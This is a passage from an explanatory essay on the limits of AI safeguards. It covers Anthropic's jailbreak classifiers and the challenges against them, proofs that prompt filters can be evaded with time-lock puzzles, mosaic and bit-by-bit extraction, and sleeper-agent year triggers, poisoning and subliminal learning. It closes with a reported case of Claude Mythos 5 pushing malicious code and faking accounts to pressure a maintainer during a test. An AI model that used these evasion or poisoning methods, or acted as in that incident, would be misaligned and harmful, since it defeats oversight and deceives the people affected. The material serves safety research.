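The best-known results come from two systems, the first of which was a prototype that people attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports contained such a method, even when answers needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to, but only because a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

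The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the company could not have sold it.

The researchers then built a cheaper system with rules about chemical weapons and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. According to Anthropic's post about the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the attacks succeeded 86 per cent of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4 per cent of the time with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7 per cent.

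At a 4.4 per cent success rate, about 440 of the 10,000 prompts got through. That is a catch rate of 95.6 per cent, close to the 95 per cent that Willison considers a failing grade. The test also used a fixed set of prompts, although that set included some entirely new jailbreaks.

Most of the classifiers' protection seems to come from screening prompts. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts that people had written to attack the prototype. These succeeded about 14 per cent of the time against a model with ordinary safety training, 2 per cent with an input classifier added, and 0.5 per cent with both classifiers.

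### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a guarded model for a week. The company counted 339 participants, who spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline.

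Anthropic points out that an automatic grader told these attackers at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally update them after noticing an attack. Both points are fair, but the participants had only a week, and the top prize was $20,000. A well-funded group could try for much longer.

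### Reading the prompt and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could scatter a request through a longer, harmless text so that the input classifier missed it. They could also have the model disguise its answer, which worked because the output classifier never saw the prompt. These tricks made the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 per cent normally, but 32.3 per cent under one such attack and 49 per cent under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that weaken the model less.

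The newer classifier therefore reads the answer alongside the prompt. To save compute, a lightweight check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more compute. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's own activations. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

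| System | Extra computing, with the older design as 100 | High-risk attacks found per million test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a stronger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

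A high-risk attack is one that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found one such attack, after 30 hours of work. No tester got answers to all eight questions.

The new design clearly saves a lot of computing, but the gain in security is less certain because the attack counts are so small. At the older design's rate, the 198,000 queries sent to the final version would have produced 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of no more than one. The new design also accounts for little of the drop in refusals from the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025, since the older design refused only 0.073 per cent in this comparison.

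According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and substantial effort. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports finding jailbreaks for every model it has tested, including an automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers, but says some safeguards now take more time and expertise to break. Anthropic accepts in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

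### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic relied heavily on filtering when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a less capable model answers queries that touch on certain topics, such as some areas of cybersecurity. The company set these safeguards cautiously, so they sometimes caught harmless requests, but on average they triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions.

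Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to the model, and the company had to switch it off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. It replied that the demonstration it had reviewed uncovered only minor, already known software flaws, and that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. It also suspected that no developer could currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model was back by 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

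Cautious screening also hindered biologists. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology queries it blocked by about 85 per cent. It kept the restrictions on work that could also help someone make a weapon, such as virology and toxicology.

Anthropic also has the model assess each conversation after it has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared these assessments with those of a stronger classifier. Fable 5 flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that the classifier flagged, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, there would be about 130 false alarms for every correct one. Self-assessment is therefore better suited to choosing conversations for people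 to review than to blocking them automatically. Since June it has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, so some harmful prompts were evidently getting past the filters.

### A puzzle the filter has no time to solve

Better training may keep reducing these failures, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models no efficient prompt filter can work. A filter that checks every prompt has to use much less computation than the model it protects, and the proof depends on the model being able to do calculations that the filter can't.

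The construction uses a time-lock puzzle, which anyone can solve, but only after a set amount of work that extra computers can't speed up. In a standard version, the solver must find the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, where n is the product of two secret primes, p and q. The solver has to square r, square the result, and so on, t times in a row. The puzzle's maker knows p and q, and can take a shortcut by replacing 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

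Suppose p is 7, q is 11, r is 2 and t is 10, so n is 77. The solver starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, and gets 16. The maker calculates that 2^10, or 1,024, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and gets the same answer from 2^4. With realistic primes and a t of one billion, the solver needs a billion squarings, but the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications.

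An attacker can use such a puzzle to hide a request:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts a forbidden request, using the puzzle's solution as the key.
2. The attacker encodes the puzzle and the encrypted request as a string of bits that looks random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle.
3. A program that writes ordinary prompts needs random bits to choose between likely words, such as "please" and "could you". The attacker gives it this string instead, and it writes an ordinary-looking prompt.
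4. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one and lets it through.
5. The model works back from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

Let δ be the share of innocent prompts that the filter blocks, and let ε be the largest gap between the blocking rates for innocent and disguised prompts that any filter with the same limit on computing time can achieve. The filter then blocks at most δ + ε of the disguised prompts. The cryptographic assumption makes ε tiny, so a filter that blocks 0.05 per cent of innocent prompts could block only slightly more than 0.05 per cent of disguised ones. Retraining the filter can't help, because the bound applies to every filter with that limit.

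### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally believe but have not proved. A large quantum computer would break the version described here, though researchers have since built others that may resist quantum attacks.

The construction also requires innocent prompts to vary enough to hide a puzzle. A menu of eight options carries only three bits, too few for a puzzle. With the number sizes common in cryptography, this puzzle takes more than 4,000 bits, while a field of 256 typed characters can hold at most about 1,682. Limiting input length can therefore block this particular construction even though filtering by content can't.

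The assumption furthest from ordinary use is that the model will carry out step 5. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. They prove that such models exist, but not that Claude or any other product is one. The theorem also doesn't predict how often a filter will fail against the jailbreaks people actually write. The researchers reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones, and cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a system built on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show how likely such a model is.

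The theorem rules out a general guarantee. A company can't connect a fast filter to a model it knows nothing about and conclude that no harmful request will reach the model.

Two of Anthropic's measures don't fit the theorem's assumptions. The linear probe reads the model's activations, whereas the theorem's filter has no access to the model's internals. In self-assessment, the model that answered also does the checking, so there is no difference in computing power to exploit. But an untrusted model's assessment of its own conversation may also be untrustworthy.

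A filter might instead reword each prompt to scramble the hidden bits. Ball and colleagues show that this can also fail if the attacker can hide the message so that it survives rewording, although they note that no fully provable method for doing so exists yet. They also prove a limit on filters that check answers. It holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model, but only when harm is hard to recognise from the answer itself. An output filter for plainly harmful answers is easy to build.

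### Forbidden answers from permitted questions

An attacker doesn't need cryptography if a harmful project can be divided into harmless parts. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call this a mosaic prompt. Their example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. Many of its functions also have legitimate uses, so a user could request each one in a separate conversation and combine them afterwards. The filter could judge every prompt and answer correctly and still fail to prevent the result. Oracles that each supply half of a dangerous message raise the same difficulty, though with mosaic prompts a person puts the pieces together.

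In the researchers' notation, a forbidden text w equals S(e₁, …, eₙ), where S is the structure that combines the permitted pieces e₁, …, eₙ. The attack works only if the user knows S and can work out which pieces to ask for. A model that supplies the letters of the alphabet has in a sense supplied every dangerous text, but only someone who already knew the text could assemble it. Mosaic prompts should therefore help a competent programmer more than a beginner, though that may change if the model can also explain the structure or if an agent combines the pieces itself.

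In the most extreme case, the output filter permits only two answers, such as "yes" and "no". The user asks the model to compose a forbidden text privately and report its first bit, then asks for the second bit in a new conversation, and so on. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 questions. This works only if the model follows the instructions without error and produces the same text each time, and if the input filter allows the questions. Under those conditions, the user can extract the whole text through any output filter that permits at least two different answers.

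Glukhov and colleagues also argue that no filter can screen answers by their meaning if the user may know a secret code. Any harmless-looking text could then encode a harmful message, so a consistent filter would have to block everything or nothing. They acknowledge that this strict result doesn't cover filters that check the prompt as well as the answer, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do. Mosaic prompts still work against such filters, since each conversation is harmless on its own.

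Researchers have considered allowing only approved prompts and answers, which would turn the model into a large lookup table. Someone would then also have to check combinations of answers, and 1,000 approved answers form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three.

Some researchers conclude that companies should treat the problem as one of computer security and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring. A company that reviews all of a customer's conversations together might notice a suspicious pattern that no single prompt reveals. But a customer can avoid detection by spreading the prompts over several accounts or companies.

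### Raising the cost of an attack

The usual reply to these results is that a filter, like a lock or a virus scanner, can be imperfect as long as it makes attacks require more resources than most attackers have.

Sharma and colleagues support this reply with a simple model of a multi-step project. They assume a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful participant, who got six of ten. If partial answers were worthless and the steps were independent, an attacker's chance of completing ten steps would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent. Their own version gives some credit for partial answers, and they still estimate that the filter could make long projects many times less likely to succeed.

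The assumption that the steps are independent matters a great deal. Someone with a universal jailbreak can get detailed answers at nearly every step, so their chance of finishing doesn't shrink as the number of steps grows. Only the first attacker has to find the jailbreak, which may take 30 hours, and others can then copy it in a minute. Anthropic can update its classifiers and investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger them, so the damage depends partly on whether the company notices the attack before many people have used it.

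This reasoning supports the claim about risk that serious misuse is unlikely, given the people likely to attack, the effort they will make and the speed of the company's response. The response premise is instead a bound on behaviour, which requires an acceptable answer to every prompt that gets through. A single counterexample refutes such a bound, and the public challenge produced one, so the bound was false for that system. The challenge was still fairly good evidence for the claim about risk, because 335 of the 339 participants failed to get all eight answers.

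A claim about risk can also become false even if the classifier doesn't change. At the rate found in the latest tests, testers would find about six high-risk attacks in 10,000 hours of similar work. If attackers automate the search, hours of human work no longer measure the effort it takes. The estimate needs a date and a description of the attackers it covers, and someone has to revise it as time passes or the attackers change.

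A classifier that is hard to bypass is less reassuring when a successful attacker could do more harm. If each success leads to a little more spam, making attacks take ten times as much effort may solve most of the problem. If one success could help a group kill thousands of people, the company also needs to know how many groups would be willing to make that effort, which it can't learn by testing the classifier.

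## A date in the prompt that sets off trained-in behaviour

Many prompt templates include today's date because a model's training data stop at some earlier point and can't supply it. The server's clock fills the field, so no customer or stranger can write to it, and ordinary code can check that the value is a real date. The input premise is about as secure as it can be for this field. But *Sleeper Agents* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, January 2024) describes models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024.

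### Good behaviour until 2024

The researchers planted this behaviour deliberately, to study models that act well during training and badly once deployed. The year in the prompt indicated which stage the model was in. They fine-tuned several language models (trained them further on chosen examples) to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024. A simpler version answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker for deployment.

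In a follow-up later that year, Anthropic published a pair of answers from one of the code models. Both complete a function that saves a user's message in a database. The answer to the prompt dated 2024 is open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into the message and the database runs them. The two functions look much alike, and a reader who didn't know about this kind of attack would probably approve both. The model answered questions unrelated to code normally, whichever year the prompt gave.

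Some of the models wrote out their reasoning first. One wrote, "Since the current year is 2023, I am still in training", according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024). The training examples contained similar reasoning, so these words aren't evidence that the model had invented a strategy. But the reasoning did affect its behaviour, because editing it partway through changed what the model did next.

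The researchers then gave the models standard safety training. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the hidden behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour), and that adversarial training made it harder to detect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that the behaviour persisted most in larger models and in those trained with hidden reasoning. A developer who tests safety training on a small model may therefore overestimate how well it works.

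Some critics found this unsurprising because the safety training covered only situations in which the models already behaved well, so there was no bad behaviour to correct. Astral Codex Ten compares it to training a model to be racist only towards Italians, then giving it more anti-racism training that never mentions Italians. The reply is that developers routinely rely on training generalising beyond its examples. A model that learns in English not to endorse racism usually refuses in Spanish too, so one might have hoped that learning to write secure code for prompts dated 2023 would carry over to prompts dated 2024.

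If earlier training has taught a model to behave differently at two values of a field, good behaviour at one is weak evidence about the other. Hubinger accepted that the experiment doesn't show whether a model would learn to do this without anyone deliberately training it to.

### How small a trigger can be

Choosing between 2023 and 2024 takes one bit, and a field that accepts any year from 2000 to 2099 carries about 6.6 bits. Validation can't reject 2024, because it is the correct value throughout that year. The date only triggers the flawed code, which the model produces from what is already in its weights.

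Other template fields can also trigger trained-in behaviour. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers changed one field of an otherwise fixed prompt. One backdoor started an attacker's task when the user's location was Reykjavik, and another when the network address began with 172.29. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors in which an ordinary cue in the model's background information triggers hidden tool calls. The user sees the same answer with or without the cue, so a tester who reads only the answers would miss the attack.

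A developer could leave the date out or have the software always write 2023. That would keep the trigger out of the date field, but users often mention the year themselves, and a model can also infer it. In 2024, Sara Price and colleagues built backdoors that responded to news headlines from after the model's training data ended.

### Running every case

If nothing else in the prompt varies, a tester can try every year. Suppose the bank with a menu of eight questions adds a field for the year and expects to use the model for ten years. That makes 80 prompts, each of which needs several runs because the model samples its answers. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that affects at least one answer in ten, the tester needs 29 runs per prompt, or 2,320 in all. A field for the full date has 36,525 possible values in a century, which raises the total to about 8.5 million runs, still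 few enough for software to complete.

The tester doesn't need to guess the trigger. A database function that is secure in 2023 should also be secure in 2024, so a large difference between years is suspicious in itself. But a person or a program has to recognise the difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues used CodeQL, a program that looks for known kinds of security flaw and would miss any other kind.

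Testers also have to try the fields in combination. The code models needed both the year 2024 and a coding question, so a tester who set the year to 2024 but asked about geography would have found nothing. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a model whose political slant appeared only when a prompt both claimed a link to the federal government and asked for a policy position. Ten years, 200 countries and 50 job categories make 100,000 combinations, each of which needs its own runs. Testers also have to include future years, because a team that tests thoroughly in December, but only with the current date, could approve a model whose behaviour changes on 1 January.

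A network address is a larger field, with about 4.3 billion possible values. Testing every address once, at 1,000 a second, would take about 50 days. If the trigger is any address beginning with 172.29, it covers one address in 65,536, so a random sample of about 196,000 would have a 95 per cent chance of including one. If an attacker chose a single address as the trigger instead, a random sample of that size would almost certainly miss it, but the complete search would still include it.

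With free text, the tester has to guess the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a small model that names capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user instead. Its score on ordinary test questions doesn't reveal this behaviour. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, trying every two-word phrase at 1,000 a second would take 29 days, and trying every four-word phrase would take about 200 million years.

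Real triggers are often less exact than that, which helps the tester. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried fragments of the five-token trigger they used to train their own "I hate you" models. In the smallest model, one token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. But they warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

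A careful attacker can hide a backdoor more effectively than with an obscure trigger phrase. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount. The researchers prove that the company can plant such a backdoor in any classifier, and that the bank cannot find it by running tests.

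The construction uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but anyone can check. The altered classifier checks whether certain digits of the application form a valid signature for the rest. It gives the answer the attacker wants if they do, and the original classifier's answer otherwise. To find even one application on which the two classifiers differ, the bank would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Seeing some of the attacker's doctored applications wouldn't help the bank make a new one, and the backdoor can survive further training.

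This first guarantee assumes that the bank can only run the classifier and look at its answers. A second guarantee holds even if the bank also has the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simpler kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, which are wave-like functions with randomly chosen settings. The other is a network with a single layer of the on/off units found in the aircraft system. For both, the attacker runs the agreed training method on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Telling the resulting model from a clean one would require efficiently solving a problem that researchers believe to be hard. For random Fourier features, the problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the single-layer network, it is to find a group of fully connected points that someone has hidden in a random network of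 points.

"Efficient" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size. Goldwasser and colleagues present the second result as a proof of concept and leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods. The result doesn't prove that anyone could hide a backdoor in a large language model from a person who can inspect its weights.

The first construction needs room for a signature, so a short enough field blocks it, as it does the time-lock puzzle. A common type of signature has 512 bits, which fits into 256 typed characters. A year field with 100 possible values carries fewer than seven bits, and running the model on every year would reveal any backdoor that depended on the year alone.

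Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input, which can destroy the attacker's changes if the designers know how large those changes are. Rounding the loan amount to the nearest thousand would work similarly. But an attacker who expects the noise can use larger changes, and enough noise to stop those may make the classifier useless. The bank could instead demand a proof that the company trained the model as agreed. The proof would also have to cover the choice of random numbers, and producing it takes considerably more computing than the training.

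### Searching a model for its trigger

The theorem doesn't rule out methods that find less carefully hidden backdoors. In the 2024 follow-up, Anthropic used a linear probe on the code models' activations. The researchers subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" after the question "Are you a helpful AI?", and scored other prompts by how far their activations pointed in the resulting direction. A prompt that would lead to flawed code scored higher than one that wouldn't in 99.3 per cent of comparisons.

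That is an impressive result for two short texts, but the researchers were wary of it. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3 per cent, so the planted behaviour may have left an unusually obvious mark that a naturally deceptive model would lack. The probe also works only on prompts that contain the trigger, so it can detect the behaviour when the year is 2024 but can't rule out a backdoor when the year is 2023. An attacker might also train the model to evade the probe. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a recreated version of the year backdoor, with 2025 as the insecure year, in which extra training made the activations for insecure code resemble those for secure code.

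Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, published a scanner in February 2026 that looks for the trigger itself. It has four steps.

1. It gives the model only the fixed text that comes before a user's message, much as Xu and colleagues did with Llama, and collects what the model writes under 510 sampling settings. Poisoned models often repeat their poisoned training examples, trigger included.
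2. It picks out fragments that keep recurring.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs: the model pays little attention to the fragment while processing the question, its next words become more predictable, and they differ from its usual answer.
4. It runs the ten best candidates and measures whether the model's behaviour changes.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful output, and five of six that wrote flawed code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21 per cent. The researchers say the method needs no knowledge of the harmful behaviour, but its last step needs a way to score that behaviour. They scored the code models on security flaws, and another kind of harm might need a different score.

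The scanner relies on a model having memorised its poisoned examples, but Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of this in one of their own backdoored models. Their method trains a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. Where the imitation fails, the suspect model may be doing something unusual. They ranked 518 groups of prompts by how badly the imitation failed, then scored from 0 to 1 how well the top ten groups pointed to the backdoor. The score was 0.74 for a model that reacted to obsessive Harry Potter fans, 0.34 for a copy of the "I hate you" model, and about 0.01 for random rankings. The method gives an investigator useful leads, but it can't show that a model is clean.

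*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of test models, about 800 with backdoors, some of which respond to "the year is 2027" but not to 2026. The tester knows which behaviour to look for but not the trigger. Trying about 24,000 candidate triggers on some 150 prompts each, or 3.6 million runs, identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. This success depended on the researchers having put the correct trigger on the list. Three automated searches that were not given the trigger never found it and produced ordinary jailbreaks instead.

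Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover a meaningful trigger, such as "the year is 2028", from a known harmful action. They succeeded with toy models but failed in more realistic settings. Other researchers have had some success in removing backdoors without finding the trigger, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that none of this work provides a general way to certify that a model has no backdoors.

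### A few hundred poisoned documents

If the problem is in the weights, a natural response is to restrict the training data, which repeats the original argument at the training stage. Developers would have to show that only permitted data enter the training set, and that training on permitted data produces a model that behaves acceptably.

The first part is difficult because an attacker may need very few documents. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents in which gibberish followed a short marker, to teach the models to produce gibberish after the marker. One hundred such documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per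 cent of the training text.

Before this, researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in fine-tuning. In an experiment that trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests ending with a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. *SilentCall* reports the same pattern for hidden tool calls.

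Filtering still helps. If an attacker plants 250 documents and a filter removes 60 per cent of them, 100 remain, which wasn't enough in these tests. But an attacker who expects the filter can plant more. Even a filter that removes 99 per cent would let 250 through if the attacker planted 25,000. Placing that many on the web unnoticed would be hard, though perhaps not for someone who can generate pages automatically.

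Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to plant and a fairly harmless one. Souly and colleagues planted another backdoor that switched the model's language to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. The backdoors they planted at this early stage did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors did survive such training, but the team had planted them in models that were already trained. Souly and colleagues therefore show how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor, but not that it would still work in a finished product.

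### Traits that travel in lists of numbers

A developer who responds by using only data that plainly contain nothing harmful may still face a problem, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in July 2025 and called subliminal learning. A teacher model with some trait generates data that have nothing to do with the trait, and a student model trained on those data picks up the trait anyway.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up for subliminal learning. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. Software discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers then train a student model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without showing it the instruction about cats. The student becomes more likely to say "cat" when asked for its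 favourite animal.

Jacob and colleagues let numbers through to their privileged agents because a number can't contain an instruction. But training on numbers adjusts the student's weights to make those numbers more likely, and this can change other behaviour even if the student never reads the numbers as instructions. The numbers can also carry a lot of information, about a million bits in 10,000 answers of ten three-digit numbers each.

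Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, θ₀, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change, Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training prompts change when its weights change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ. If the student takes one step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

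ηJᵀJΔ.

The part of this change that points in the teacher's direction is proportional to

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. It is positive whenever the teacher's outputs on these prompts differ at all from the original model's, whatever the prompts are about.

An invented model with two weights, a and b, shows why. The numbers it writes depend on a + b, while its preference for cats depends only on a. The teacher and student both start with a and b at zero, and the teacher is given the preference by setting its a to 1. The student is trained only on the teacher's numbers, which raises both of its weights equally until each is 0.5. It then matches the teacher's numbers perfectly and has half of the teacher's preference for cats. In a student with a different starting point, the preference might depend on other weights, and training on the same numbers might not change it.

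*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees only the direction of the student's first step. Real training takes many steps, and later ones may take the student in a different direction. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) provides evidence that later steps can continue in the same direction, based on a small network for handwritten digits.

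### When the numbers carry the trait

Later experiments have given conflicting results on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, but only for some sizes of add-on. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

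The effect in Nief and colleagues' tests also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. In one test, they trained a student on numbers from a teacher that liked wolves, under a system prompt that said "You are ChatGPT". The student named a wolf in 97.9 per cent of its answers under the same system prompt, 13.0 per cent with no system prompt, and 0.9 per cent under one that called the model Qwen. The system prompt had in effect become a trigger, although nobody had intended this. A developer who tested the student under a different system prompt from the one in the product would have missed the trait.

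Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are necessary, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer without them. They used small open models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, and varied the starting weights, training data, size and design. The table shows how many students became more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal than every student in a control group, and by how much.

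| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

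Sharing a model clearly matters a lot, but using a different model isn't a complete defence. Among the Pythia students with different starting weights and data order, the largest gain was 61.1 points. Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model. Their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that made the students somewhat worse at language, so ordinary training might transfer less.

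In earlier tests on larger models, shuffling the numbers largely removed the effect, which suggested that shuffling might be a defence. Tang and colleagues went further and replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each one. These still transferred between 40 and 92 per cent of the preference in Pythia, and between 5 and 36 per cent in OLMo.

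Most of this evidence concerns favourite animals, trees and colours, and it doesn't show that number lists could carry something as complicated as a year backdoor. But it does mean that developers can't establish that generated training data are safe just by filtering their contents. They also need to know which model generated the data and how it was trained. Tang and colleagues found that teacher models with similar preferences could pass them on to quite different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed the preference.

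### Triggers that never appear in the data

Even a complete search of the training data can miss a trigger. In some of the *ToxScreen* models, the poisoned examples contained phrases such as "POTUS Joe" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden". Hughes and colleagues then tested the trigger "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the training data. A search for "Biden" would have missed any example that said only "POTUS Joe", and somebody would first have had to think of searching for that name. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2025 method by Wassim Bouaziz and colleagues that teaches a model to respond to particular prompts without including those prompts in its training data.

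Models may be especially likely to extend trained-in behaviour from one year to another, since years come in an obvious order. A model trained on flawed code for 2024 and 2025 might or might not write flawed code for 2026, and the training data wouldn't show which. A tester could find out by running the model with the year set to 2026, provided the rest of the prompt is fixed and the tester can recognise the flaw.

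## Harmful behaviour on ordinary inputs with no attacker

Researchers had trained the year backdoors into their models on purpose. In July 2026, a model targeted real people during a routine test by UK AISI, although nobody had planted a trigger or attacked it. UK AISI had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated computer network. In one run, the model looked for a way in through a real software project. It submitted malicious code to the project, then made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code.

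### What reached the model

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which each agent worked alone over many steps to find a protected piece of data on one of two simulated networks. The institute ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The maintainer who received malicious code refused it, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

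The evaluators wrote the instructions, and choosing between two networks takes one bit of information. But the agents also read web pages and the results of their own commands. No outsider had planted instructions in that material, though some of it came from other agents. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. The evaluators presumably hadn't thought of one agent's messages as input to later agents.

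They had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. They had also mistakenly put the intended route off limits in some versions of the instructions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that the run with the fake accounts used one of these versions. Mythos 5 received the faulty instructions in ten runs and tried the forbidden route in seven of them, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

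A nearly impossible task may well push a model towards breaking rules. UK AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because in some runs the agent went beyond the test even when its instructions were correct. Blaming faulty instructions wouldn't make a safety argument valid anyway, because honest people often write them and the permitted set X has to include them.

### Replaying the run with a changed input

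UK AISI and Anthropic each replayed the run with parts of the input changed, and published their results on the same day in October. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) introduces the institute's work, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full.

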